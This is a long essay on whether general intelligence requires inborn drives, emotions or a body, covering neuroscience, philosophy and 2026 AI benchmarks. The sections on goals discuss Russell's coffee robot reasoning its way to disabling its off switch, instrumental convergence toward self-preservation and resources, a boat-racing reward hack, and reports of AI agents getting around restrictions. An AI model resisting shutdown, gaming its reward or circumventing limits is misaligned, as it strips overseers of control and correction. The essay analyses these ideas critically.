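In Byrnes's account, the steering subsystem supplies the reward, r. The learning subsystem supplies both values, V(s) and V(s′), and the discount is a setting of the learning process. So the steering subsystem is the original source of motivation, but most of what people consciously pursue also depends on learning. People come to value money, for example, because they learn that it leads to food, comfort and other people's approval.

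The reward itself can depend on learning too. A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond according to how closely each note matches the song it remembers, and these error signals weaken when the bird sings to a mate. An inborn circuit may make the bird want to match its tutor, but the bird needs its memory of the song to judge whether it has succeeded. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different parts of the fly's learning centre, so even a small brain seems to use several training signals where the formula has one.

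A machine can learn from a much simpler reward. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, received +1 for winning a chess game and −1 for losing, and it learned to play better than any human. It developed all its elaborate strategies by practicing to win. This reward is enough for chess because a game ends quickly and has a clear winner.

Byrnes expects general intelligence to need somewhat more, at least early in training. In some video games, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, rewards are so rare that a program hardly ever finds one by chance. Researchers made progress on that game by also rewarding programs for finding something new. Byrnes thinks a general learner would need a similar curiosity drive, and perhaps a tendency to pay attention to people and speech. Later it could look for information because information is useful. He doesn't think it would need hunger, fear or social instincts.

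If he is right, engineers would have to replace one function of the steering subsystem but could leave out most of the human version. The separability claim would then be true in the same limited sense as for the basal ganglia, whose gating a small transformer learned to do by other means. It is still uncertain how little would be enough. Language models already avoid part of the problem, because engineers have chosen what the models attend to by training them on human writing.

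### Emotion as a guide to decisions

In the 1990s the neurologist Antonio Damasio argued that people need emotions to make good decisions. Some of his patients scored well on intelligence tests but managed their lives badly. One of them, whom he calls Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994), lost his job and his savings after surgeons removed a brain tumour, although he could still discuss his problems intelligently. These patients had damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, which is neocortex, so their cases don't show what happens to a person without the older brain.

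Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested such patients with a card game in 1994. Players chose cards from four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card, but their occasional penalties were so large that a player lost a net $250 over every ten cards. The other two paid $50 a card and had smaller penalties, so a player gained a net $250 over every ten. Healthy players gradually moved to the $50 decks, while the patients kept returning to the $100 decks.

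In later experiments, healthy players began to sweat slightly before they reached for a bad deck. The patients didn't, although they did sweat after winning or losing money. They seemed to register the reward, r, but could no longer use a good estimate of value, V, when choosing. Damasio proposed that feelings in the body mark some options as bad before a person has worked out why.

Other researchers have found simpler explanations. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) questioned healthy players more closely and found that those who chose well usually already knew which decks were better, so they may not have needed a warning from the body. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) changed the order of the cards so that the bad decks no longer began with a run of attractive wins. Patients with the same type of damage then played about as well as other people. Their main difficulty may have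 been abandoning a choice that had worked at first.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, applied a similar idea to AI in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He described a man who had lost his emotions through brain damage. The man still spoke well and could solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions might work somewhat like a value function, the V in the formula. With a value function, a chess player who blunders a piece can tell at once that something has gone wrong and learn from it before the game ends.

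One man's story is weak evidence, and in the same interview Sutskever said that a machine could do anything without a value function that it could do with one, only more slowly. Still, he and Damasio both give a reason to doubt that emotions mainly hinder thinking. A person who had to work out every consequence before choosing socks would have little time for anything else. But a machine may need only an estimate of how good each option is, without any feeling about it. AlphaZero estimates from any position how likely each side is to win, and we don't need to assume that it feels anything to explain how it does this.

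### Hawkins's machine without drives

Hawkins devotes one chapter of *A Thousand Brains* to the existential risks of machine intelligence and another to those of human intelligence. He explained his argument about machines in the later of his Lex Fridman Podcast interviews. He compares the model of the world that an intelligent system learns to a map, which a traveller can use to reach a town but which has no goals of its own.

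He traces the wish to live to evolution, not intelligence. The hummingbird in his garden, for example, cares for its young without being clever. A machine equivalent to the neocortex would have no such history, so it wouldn't mind being switched off. It would pursue only the goals people gave it. An intelligent car could learn its owner's habits, but it would not get tired of driving and decide to do something else.

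In his book, Hawkins calls it doubly improbable that a machine would pursue a harmful goal and refuse to stop. The machine would have to accept its first instruction and ignore all later ones, and it would also have to control enough of the world's resources to defeat every attempt to stop it.

Hawkins rejects the idea that an intelligent machine would come to threaten humanity through goals of its own, but in the interview he still calls AI a dangerous technology and says he is "totally worried" about people misusing it. He is also afraid of anything that can copy itself, an ability he thinks requires no intelligence.

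The argument is strongest against the assumption that any intelligent machine must be ambitious or afraid of death, since the ability to model the world doesn't seem to require either. But Hawkins also says in the interview that an intelligent system needs more than a neocortex equivalent. It also needs goals, safeguards and some form of embodiment, which may be virtual. So the harmless machine in his argument is only one part of the machine he expects people to build. Byrnes, who agrees with much of Hawkins's account of the brain, makes this objection. The learning part and its goals have to be safe together, and that depends on what the goals are, which Hawkins says little about.

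Someone could try to build the map without the goals. People would ask it questions and decide for themselves what to do with the answers. Byrnes once liked this idea but came to doubt that such a machine would be very capable. Solving a hard problem involves choosing what to think about next, breaking the problem into parts and giving up on approaches that don't work. He thinks people learn these habits partly because good ones bring rewards. If so, a system without any reward might answer easy questions well but struggle with hard ones. He also expects people to want machines that act for them, whatever the risks.

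Developers first train a language model to predict text, which gives it something like a map of what people write. They then go beyond the map by building a reward from people's judgements of the model's answers and using it to adjust the model, as Chen and Macosko describe. A chatbot that can use software tools also gets a specific task from its user, and none of these steps needs a hypothalamus.

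A reward can also produce a goal that nobody intended. Chen and Macosko retell the case of a program that was supposed to win a boat-racing game but learned to score more by driving in circles and collecting bonuses. Hawkins, quoted in the book review *A new theory of intelligence*, says that machines won't have human-like drives "unless we purposely put them there". The boat's behaviour was nothing like a human drive, but the people who set the reward caused it by accident.

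### How one goal can lead to others

Hawkins assumes that a machine would protect itself only if someone gave it a wish to survive. But the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a capable system that plans ahead would tend to protect itself whatever its goal was, because almost any goal is easier to reach if the system stays in operation. It would tend to keep the same goal and seek more resources for the same reason. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) and called it instrumental convergence. Omohundro's "drives" come from planning, not from an inborn reward as drives in Byrnes's sense do.

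Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. Suppose it gets 1 unit of reward for delivering the coffee, and there is a 50% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its expected reward is 0.5 units. If it could first disable its off switch without penalty, its expected reward would rise to 1 unit. Fear plays no part in this calculation, so the robot would have the same reason to disable the switch without any machinery for fear.

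The result depends on the numbers. If the robot lost 0.6 units by disabling the switch, it could expect only 0.4 that way and would do better to leave the switch alone. Russell's solution is to make the machine uncertain about what people want. Someone reaching for the switch is then evidence that the machine is doing something wrong, which gives it a reason to let them use it.

Protecting a switch is also far short of taking over the world. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined the argument in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) by working out mathematically what an agent would tend to do if its desires were picked at random. He found some tendency to keep its desires unchanged, to leave less to chance and to prefer choices that leave more options open later. He found no such tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that his results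 support the prediction of catastrophe at best weakly.

Real developers don't pick goals at random, which could make things better or worse. They try to train machines to be helpful and to accept correction, but they also reward success at long, difficult tasks, where it helps to have resources and stay in operation. Byrnes gives three reasons, two based on competition and one on training, to expect a ruthless AI to which instrumental convergence would fully apply. He calls all three "directionally valid", which suggests they make such an AI more likely but not certain.

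So Hawkins is wrong that a machine would protect itself only if someone designed it to. How strongly it would protect itself depends on its goals, how far ahead it plans and how difficult its developers have made it for it to resist them. Hawkins also considers it improbable that a machine would have the enormous resources needed to defeat every attempt to stop it, and the coffee robot example does not refute that.

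### Do intelligence and goals come apart?

Hawkins and Bostrom disagree about how dangerous intelligent machines would be, but both assume that intelligence and goals can be separated. Hawkins concludes that a machine can be intelligent without having any goals, while Bostrom concludes, in what is known as the orthogonality thesis, that it can have almost any goal, including a terrible one.

In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University, describes human intelligence as a closely integrated system whose emotions, desires and sense of self can't easily be separated. She expects a generally intelligent machine's goals to develop along with the rest of its intelligence, through its life in human society, and doubts that engineers could simply insert them. She criticises Russell's example of a machine that is given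 the job of restoring the climate and decides to get rid of all the people. She thinks a machine capable of that would also have the common sense and social judgement to see that it was a bad idea.

Mitchell also suspects that supposed weaknesses such as emotions and "irrational" biases may be part of what makes people generally intelligent. She borrows an example from Douglas Hofstadter, who suggested in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a thinking computer might not be able to add fast. A person's neurons perform rapid calculations, but the person can't use that speed to add up a grocery bill. A machine's thinking might be similarly cut off from the speed of its hardware. Mitchell acknowledges that she can't prove any of this.

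The example is the weakest part of her case. Even if a thinking machine could not use its own circuits for arithmetic, it could use a calculator, as people do. Current AI systems can already run software to do sums.

Her point about common sense does not distinguish understanding what people want from caring about it. Some people with psychopathy can explain why an action is wrong but do it anyway, because the wrongness doesn't bother them. Similarly, a machine could understand that its makers had not meant it to harm anyone, but this would change its behaviour only if it had some reason to respect their intentions.

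However, human cases can't show whether general intelligence could develop without any human motives. People with psychopathy still get hungry, enjoy praise and want things from other people. S.M. lost most of her fear and kept a normal level of intelligence, but she had many other drives left. These cases show only that general intelligence can survive without particular motives. AlphaZero had one very simple goal, but it played board games, and Mitchell could fairly call it the kind of narrow savant she has in mind.

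Mitchell's argument is as much a problem for Hawkins as for Russell. If goals develop together with intelligence and engineers can't insert them, then engineers can't reliably leave them out or insert safe ones either. Her confidence that such a machine will be sensible depends on it picking up human values along with human knowledge. Language models may partly do this, since they learn about both from the same writing, but that writing also contains lies, revenge and excuses.

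Byrnes's model may not apply to language models at all. In *My AGI safety research*, a December 2025 review of his work, he says the threat he is working on is a learning algorithm like the cortex's, which he believes is different from language models and more powerful. Asterisk's essay accepts that his account of the brain will be of little use for AI safety if language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence. The argument from instrumental convergence applies more broadly, to any system that plans towards a goal, however it got that goal.

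In 2025 and 2026 AI companies and outside researchers reported several cases of AI agents going beyond their instructions while trying to complete a task. These agents had no hypothalamus or brainstem, so a machine evidently doesn't need inborn drives to do things its operators don't want. This counts against Hawkins's expectation that such behaviour would have to be designed in. The cases are much weaker evidence that the agents want to survive or gain power. An agent that gets around a restriction may only be trying to finish its task, or it may be repeating something that earned a reward in training or imitating behaviour it learned from human writing. Researchers would have better evidence of a lasting drive if an agent pursued the same aim across many unrelated tasks, even when doing so made the tasks harder.

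## Does general intelligence need a body?

A body probably matters a lot to how people become intelligent, but nobody has shown that intelligence requires one. The best human evidence comes from people who lack some ordinary bodily experience, such as those born blind or without arms. They understand more than the strongest theories of embodiment predict. But they all sense and move in other ways, so their cases can't show what would happen to a mind with no body.

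Writers who say that intelligence needs a body can mean at least four different things:

- A mind needs a body to develop. It has to learn by sensing and moving, even if it could later manage without.
- A mind needs a body to keep working. Thinking would fail or fade if the body stopped contributing to it.
- A mind needs a body for its symbols to mean anything. Without one, its words and internal states would not be about the world.
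- A mind needs a body only to be like a human mind. It could be intelligent without one, but it would lack some human concepts, feelings or interests.

If a body is necessary only for human-like intelligence, a disembodied machine could still be superintelligent, because it would not have to think as people do. Any of the other versions of the claim would be a serious obstacle if true. The versions also need different evidence. Someone paralysed at 40 can show whether thinking continues without movement, but has had 40 years to learn from moving. A child who has never walked tells us more about development.

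### Skilled drivers, simple robots and carried kittens

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the first famous case against disembodied AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Most AI programs of the time applied explicit rules to stored facts. Dreyfus replied that people get through most of life by skilled coping, which means responding directly to a situation without consulting rules or a description of it. For example, a learner driver may follow a rule about when to change gear, but an experienced driver responds to the sound of the engine and the feel of the hill, and can do so while holding a conversation. Dreyfus thought nobody could write this knowledge down as rules, because every rule would need further rules about when to apply it. People avoid this problem because their bodies, needs and habits make some things stand out as relevant.

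This argument is strong against the programs he had in mind but weaker against a network that learns from examples, because nobody has to write down its rules and it can learn skills it can't explain. Such a network might still need a body to learn common sense, but the failure of written rules doesn't show that it would.

Rodney Brooks, who built robots at MIT, argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that a robot could act without first building a detailed internal model of its surroundings and planning with it. Many researchers thought this step was necessary. Brooks gave his robots several layers of control, each connecting sensors to motors. The lowest layer stopped the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and another sent it towards distant places. The robot could detect a wall with its sensors, so it didn't need a central map to locate it.

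Brooks also argued from evolution that reasoning must be fairly simple once an animal can sense and move well, since those abilities took an enormously long time to evolve, while language and expert knowledge appeared very recently. But the time evolution took is a doubtful measure of difficulty, because some abilities may have done little to help our ancestors have more children. Skill at algebra is a likely example. Also, someone planning for next winter or proving a theorem about infinite sets can't look at what they are thinking about, so they need something in the mind to represent it.

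Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch went further in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). Their theory, enaction, is that an animal's own activity helps determine what world it lives in, so the animal doesn't simply form a picture of a ready-made world. Colour is one of their main examples. Surfaces reflect light of many wavelengths, but which surfaces look alike depends on an animal's eyes and brain, which evolved together with the way it lives.

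They also cite an experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark, except for sessions in which one kitten walked around and pulled another in a basket. The two kittens saw nearly the same things. But when the researchers let them go, the one that had walked behaved normally, while the one that had ridden bumped into objects as though it were blind. This is good evidence that moving around is how animals learn to guide their movements by sight, but it doesn't show that reasoning develops in the same way.

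In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed that a person's mind can include things outside the head. Their example is Otto, an imaginary man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, as someone else would remember it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does the job of a memory and is therefore part of Otto's mind. A computer program could use a file in the same way, so the argument gives little support to the claim that intelligence needs a body. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) adds that comparing a notebook to ordinary memory assumes that some thinking happens without outside tools.

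### How symbols come to mean something

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-only dictionary would find that every definition led only to more symbols, never to a horse or a river. Harnad thought a computer that only manipulated symbols would be in the same position.

Harnad's solution was to connect some basic symbols to the ability to recognise what they refer to through the senses. Other symbols could then get their meaning from combinations of these. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from words alone that a zebra is a striped horse. So even on his account, a system needs some contact with the world, but not direct experience of everything it thinks about. It's less clear that it needs a whole body, since a system with only a fixed camera can learn to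 tell horses from cows.

Many psychologists have proposed that concepts are more closely connected to the body, so that a person who thinks about kicking partly reuses the brain systems for moving a leg. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (Ostarek and Bottini, 2021) calls this reuse simulation and reviews the evidence for it. Brain scans show that words for actions often activate areas that control movement. In a well-known experiment, people read a sentence about an eagle in the sky and then saw a picture of an eagle. They recognised it faster when its wings were spread than when its wings were folded, which suggested that they had already pictured a flying bird.

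Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza objected in 2008 that results like these don't show what concepts are made of. A concept might be abstract, not in the format of any particular sense, and activity might spread from it to the brain areas for seeing or moving. A dog that has learned to expect food when a bell rings will drool at the sound, but it doesn't recognise the bell by drooling. The eagle experiment has a similar weakness, because the sentence could make an abstract idea of spread wings more available and so speed up recognition without any mental picture.

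In Mahon and Caramazza's own theory, abstract concepts interact with the systems for sensing and moving. Without that connection, a concept would be "isolated" or "impoverished", but a person would still have it. They thought a better test would be to see how understanding changes when the motor system is damaged or suppressed.

Ostarek and Bottini separate three possible results of such a test. Without simulation, people might be unable to understand anything, they might understand less well, or they might understand just as well.

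### People born without arms

Caramazza later ran a test of this kind with Gilles Vannuscorps. According to motor simulation theories, we understand other people's actions by simulating the movements in our own motor system. If so, someone born without arms should find it harder to understand what a person throwing a ball is doing, because they can't simulate the throw.

Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, found no such difficulty in eight experiments with people whose arms were missing or severely shortened from birth. There were five of them, according to the conference abstract *Motor simulation does not underlie action perception* (2015), and the researchers compared them with people of similar age and education. Despite some variation, the five were as good as the comparison group at recognising, predicting and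 remembering arm movements. Like the comparison group, they tended to see a moving arm slightly ahead of where it really was, unless that position would be awkward for a real arm. So people who had never moved an arm showed a pattern that researchers had taken as a sign that observers were using their own motor systems.

A larger follow-up gave a more complicated result. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, tested eight people born without arms, including the original five, and 27 people with ordinary limbs. They first showed clips of an actress miming 20 actions, such as playing the guitar. Each clip began at a third of a second and got longer in small steps until the viewer could name the action. The people born without arms needed a median of 4.3 steps, and the others 4.7.

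The researchers then showed an actor as just 12 moving dots, one for each of his main joints and one for his head. The seven participants who had legs recognised a median of 18 out of 20 actions that didn't depend on the arms but only 10 out of 20 arm actions. The comparison group recognised 17 and 14. The eighth participant, who was born without arms or legs, did worse than the comparison group on both kinds. When an actor mimed the same arm actions in ordinary video, almost everyone recognised all of them.

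Vannuscorps and Caramazza had earlier concluded that people could interpret even such poor images efficiently without motor simulation. After the follow-up, they changed their minds and now think that people usually recognise actions by sight but may fall back on their own experience of moving when the picture is unclear. That fits Ostarek and Bottini's second possibility, in which simulation helps understanding but isn't necessary for it.

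The group was small, with only eight people, and varied. One had no arms but had working hands just below the shoulders, so "born without arms" doesn't always mean having no experience of using hands. The participants may also have developed unusually good vision for other people's movements to compensate. Vannuscorps and Caramazza think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because some people who lose control of their movements later in life also recognise actions normally. They cite a patient, J.R., whose brain areas for controlling movement, including the basal ganglia, wasted away. Over three years he became steadily worse at performing actions but stayed as fast and accurate as other people at recognising them.

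Studies of other kinds of paralysis have found much the same. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports that people born unable to move their faces can read other people's expressions efficiently, though it notes that their vision may have compensated. In *Embodying functionally relevant action sounds in patients with spinal cord injury*, paraplegic patients recognised the sounds of leg actions as well as other people did. In earlier studies, though, patients with spinal cord injuries had been less sensitive to human movement shown as moving dots.

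The results are less consistent when people have to decide whether a picture shows a left or a right hand. Most people answer more slowly when the hand is in a position they would find hard to copy. In *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task*, a man born without arms was as quick and accurate as other people and was slowed by the same awkward positions. But Ostarek and Bottini also cite people born with one or both hands missing who typically took about a second longer than others.

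These findings count against the idea that people need their own motor system to understand actions. They count less against a broader theory of embodiment, because everyone in these studies had learned about actions through other senses. For example, a man who has never had arms has still watched other people use theirs. Ostarek and Bottini therefore recommend studying things people can experience through only one sense.

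### What blind people know about colour

People can see colour but can't touch or hear it, so it is a good test of the idea that concepts consist of traces of experience. If that idea is right, people blind from birth should have no real concept of red.

Marina Bedny, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, and her colleagues have studied what blind people know about things that sighted people learn by looking. In one study, blind and sighted people rated how similar in meaning two words were, including verbs for giving off light, such as "sparkle", and for looking, such as "stare". The two groups gave extremely similar ratings. Ostarek and Bottini point out that this isn't a decisive test, because the ratings mostly depended on how intense or steady something was, and a blind person can learn about both from sounds.

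Blind and sighted people differed more on questions about animals. People blind from birth often didn't know what colour animals were. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that both groups judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind and sighted people mimed objects and listed their features, and they also differed most on animals. The two groups shared a lot of knowledge but differed in fine detail.

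Some of these gaps may have little to do with the nature of concepts. Sighted people rarely mention that an elephant is grey, so a blind person has few chances to hear it, and the fact is seldom useful. Blind people know more about the colours of fruit, perhaps because a green banana isn't ripe and a black one may be rotten. Like sighted people, they also expect two lemons to have the same colour but know that two cars may not. Some can judge which colours resemble each other well enough that their answers reproduce the usual colour wheel.

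Blind people might think of each colour as some other sensation. In 1690, John Locke described a blind man who compared scarlet to the sound of a trumpet. To see whether blind people generally do this, researchers scanned the brains of blind and sighted people while they compared the names of colours. In sighted people, activity in a visual area that processes colour reflected how similar the colours were, while in blind people this similarity was reflected in parts of the temporal lobe that process language. Ostarek and Bottini conclude that people can have a concept without simulating the relevant experience, though they acknowledge that scans alone can't show what a brain area contributes.

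This weakens the claim that every word needs its own connection to the speaker's senses. But blind people learn about colour from sighted people, so their knowledge still depends on someone's sight. It is also incomplete, since a blind person may understand that orange lies between red and yellow without knowing what any of them looks like.

Experiments with sighted volunteers suggest that the senses do contribute to ordinary thinking. Flickering, meaningless patterns made people worse at judging whether a table is round but not at judging whether it is furniture. In a study of 205 people, a visual task with nonsense shapes interfered more with thinking about a word when people had more visual experience of what it referred to. People squeezing a ball were slower to name a tool whose handle pointed towards the busy hand. If the effect in the eagle experiment depended on a mental picture,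 visual patterns should have removed it, but they did not reliably do so. People seem to use their senses when a question is about how something looks or feels, but can often answer other questions without them.

### When most movement is impossible

Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Many children with it never walk, but their intelligence is usually normal. They are somewhat like the kitten in the basket, because they see the world mostly while other people move them through it, but they still learn to reason. This is fairly good evidence against the idea that children have to explore on foot to become intelligent. It's weaker evidence against the idea that action plays any role, since most of these children can use their hands, speak and choose what to look at. The most severe cases are the hardest to assess, because ordinary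 tests require a child to talk or point.

Locked-in syndrome usually follows a stroke in the brainstem. The patient is awake and aware but can move almost nothing except the eyes. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor, dictated *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* (1997) in this condition by blinking one eyelid when an assistant reciting the alphabet reached the right letter. He could still remember, plan and write well, so thinking doesn't depend on continual movement. But he had already lived for more than 40 years in a healthy body, so his case doesn't show whether he could have developed those abilities without one.

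None of these people lacked a body. Bauby could see and hear, and his brain still helped regulate his heart and hormones and received signals from inside his body. His case therefore isn't a good test of Damasio's theory that bodily feelings guide decisions. Chalmers notes that Helen Keller, who is sometimes given as an example of a mind cut off from the senses, had touch, taste, smell and the sense of her own body, and that she was not born deaf or blind. He doesn't know of anyone who has lacked every sense since birth, and he thinks such a person would very likely never learn to think.

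### Could anything think without senses?

Chalmers nevertheless argues that thinking doesn't require senses. Other possible thinkers may differ from humans. He imagines a "pure thinker" that has never had any senses, including a sense of its own body, and can't form mental images.

In the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna described a man created floating in the air who could see nothing and could not feel his limbs, and thought that this man would still know that he existed. But the floating man has senses that he isn't using, so he is not quite a pure thinker, which would have no senses at all. Chalmers's simplest example of a pure thinker is a machine that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

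Chalmers argues that we can conceive of such a machine without any obvious contradiction, and that anything we can conceive of in this way is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. He considers several possible reasons. He finds it plausible that the concept *red* is partly made of sensory experience, but not that *two* is. He accepts that a thought about *water* gets its content from the thinker's surroundings, because a being with no connection to water could at best think of it under some description, but he sees no reason to accept the same for *plus*. As for theories based on the body or on action, he allows that some thinking may involve the body but finds little reason to believe that all thinking does.

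The step from what we can conceive to what is possible is the one most open to doubt. Water turned out to be H₂O, and thinking might also turn out to have a hidden nature, one that involves the senses. A thinker we imagine without senses would then only seem to think. Chalmers replies that a machine that met every ordinary condition for thinking would be on a par with a human thinker, even if we called its activity something else. This is a good reply if the question is what machines could achieve. But failing to find an obstacle doesn't show that there isn't one, and Chalmers more or less accepts this when he calls his arguments far from conclusive.

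Even if he is right, his machine may be impossible to build. He assumes that it already has the concepts of arithmetic and doesn't explain how it would acquire them without input. So he gives a reason to doubt that all symbols need senses to have meaning, but hardly any reason to doubt that a mind needs experience to develop.

Chalmers thinks a pure thinker could reason about logic, causes and its own existence, and could propose mathematical theories about what lies outside it. But it could not fully understand *red*, *loud* or *painful*, or what it is to walk or dance. It probably could not think about Barack Obama either, because nothing would connect its thoughts to him.

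Language would remove much of this limitation. If a pure thinker could read and write, it could learn about Obama and think about him. His name would reach it through a chain of speakers and writers that began with people who had met him. Blind people learn about colour in a similar way. This gives Chalmers an answer to Harnad's dictionary problem, because people who can see and touch things have already used the words that reach such a system. The system still wouldn't fully understand *red*, which fits the narrower claim that human-like intelligence needs a body.

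Chalmers counts any input from outside as a "sense", so by his definition a chatbot that receives text has a sense and isn't a pure thinker. He claims that a lack of eyes and ears wouldn't prevent such systems from thinking, but he doesn't claim that they do think. He also suggests that training on a huge amount of text may give them much of the background knowledge that Dreyfus thought machines lacked.

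Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, give embodiment a larger role. They say that besides language, people needed embodiment, invention, complex inference and self-awareness for their most distinctive achievements, such as symphonies and scientific theories. That may well be true, since a composer draws on a lifetime of hearing, breathing and dancing. But it doesn't show that a machine would need the same things to discover something equally important.

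### Grounding without a body

Two papers from January 2026 disagree on whether intelligence needs a body. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, say that an intelligent system's symbols must connect consistently to something outside them, which could be a digital environment. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not enough.

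Ma and Narayanan start with five published definitions of intelligence. They argue that anything would satisfy all five if it had four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of cause and effect, and the ability to learn from experience. They then argue that a program could have each of these properties without a body. For example, it could learn about causes by acting in a digital environment and seeing what changes. If both arguments are right, a program could be intelligent without a body.

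Ma and Narayanan's case that grounding is necessary is weaker. They say that every property except prediction requires grounding and that prediction alone satisfies none of the five definitions, so intelligence requires grounding. But they have argued only that the four properties are enough for intelligence, and other things might be enough too. Similarly, winning the lottery is enough to make someone rich and requires a ticket, but people can get rich without a ticket. They would also have to show that every intelligent system needs at least one of the three properties that they think require grounding. That is plausible, since it's hard to imagine an intelligent system that neither pursues a goal nor learns anything.

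Ma and Narayanan also consider the view that intelligence grows out of a living body's effort to stay alive, which Varela and Damasio defended in different forms. They reply that survival is just a long and difficult goal in a changing world, and that a sufficiently demanding digital goal could give a machine the same kind of practice. This will not satisfy someone who thinks nothing can matter to a system unless it can die, but that objection is about whether the machine cares, not how well it solves problems.

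Ma and Narayanan's main example still relies partly on a human body. They imagine a program that earns money on the internet by selling software and other work. A cooperative person transfers the money, verifies accounts and gets past checks designed to keep bots out. The program has to come up with all the ideas itself, so the example does separate planning from physical action, but the program succeeds partly because a person acts for it. Ma and Narayanan also concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in an embodied system, and that a body may be the only practical way to learn an intuitive sense of physics. They are therefore claiming only that general intelligence is possible without a body, and an engineer could accept that and still decide to build a robot.

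Fellous and colleagues give mainly biological reasons for their hypothesis. The only examples of general intelligence that everyone accepts have bodies. Animals such as octopuses and chimpanzees also behave intelligently, and their behaviour is evolutionarily continuous with ours. A system that explores and changes its surroundings would also get rewards and punishments meaningful to it, which would help it adapt when conditions change.

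The first reason is weak. Every accepted example of general intelligence has a body, but every one is also made of living cells and had parents. Evolution can produce only things that survive and reproduce, so any intelligent thing it produced would have a body, whether or not intelligence requires one. Continuity with other animals shows how human intelligence arose, but not whether it could arise in another way. The point about exploration is better, but it's a reason to think that a body would help, not that one is necessary. Fellous and colleagues also suggest describing intelligence as adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce. A disembodied program could hardly meet that description, even if it were very good at proving theorems.

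Much of the papers' disagreement comes from how they define embodiment. Ma and Narayanan define it as being present in physical space. Fellous and colleagues count a physical, biological or simulated system as embodied if it is autonomous, senses its environment and acts on it. They add that such a system generally has a body subject to the physics of its world and a lasting identity.

| System | Embodied for Ma and Narayanan? | Embodied for Fellous and colleagues? |
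|---|---|---|
| Robot that explores a building by itself | Yes | Yes |
| Simulated animal in a simulated landscape | No | Yes |
| Program that works by itself on the internet | No | Unclear |
| Program that only answers questions | No | Probably not |

If a simulated animal became generally intelligent, that would be consistent with both papers. The program working on the internet is a more useful case. It senses and acts in some sense, and it may keep files that give it a continuing history, but it has no limbs and its environment has nothing like gravity. If such a program became generally intelligent, then intelligence wouldn't require a body in any ordinary sense, though it might still require the ability to act and find out what happened, which is all Hawkins asks for.

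Fellous and colleagues also suggest that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence and that embodiment may be the key to the "actual" kind. Unless they say what an actually intelligent system could do that a simulated one could not, no achievement by a disembodied machine could count against their hypothesis.

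## What have AI systems without bodies shown so far?

By late 2026, AI systems without bodies could work out the rules of unfamiliar games and solve nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems, while robots still struggled with housework. This is strong evidence that a system can do a great deal of thinking without a body of its own. It is much weaker evidence that intelligence could develop in a world without bodies, because these systems learned from text written by people with bodies.

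### Learning a game by playing it

The most informative results come from GPT-6 Astra, a language model that OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. Astra can operate software but has no physical body. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, responded to Astra by announcing that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that he didn't specify a test or a definition, and compares Astra's results with the many tests researchers have proposed.

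One of these, ARC-AGI-3, requires a system to learn by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, puts the system in an unfamiliar game-like environment without written instructions. The system has to explore, work out the goal and how the environment behaves, and plan its moves. For example, it might discover that one action slides a block and that the block opens a door. People can solve all the environments. According to the foundation, the best AI model scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026.

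Six months later, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that shows a model the environment and carries out its moves. It scored 99.9% with another harness that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The extra help was with memory, and a person who lost her train of thought between moves would probably do worse too. ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

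ARC Prize warns that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system has general intelligence. But Hawkins says that a learner has to act and observe the results, and the test comes close to requiring this. Astra did it in software environments, without a body, which counts against the idea that learning by exploring requires one. The result doesn't show that a system could learn everything this way, since Astra already knew a great deal from its training.

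### Mathematics, and some less impressive scores

OpenAI also reports that Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a mathematics test from the research organisation Epoch AI. The score calls for a little caution because OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, although Epoch withholds some. Still, the problems are hard for professional mathematicians, and very few people could solve more than a handful.

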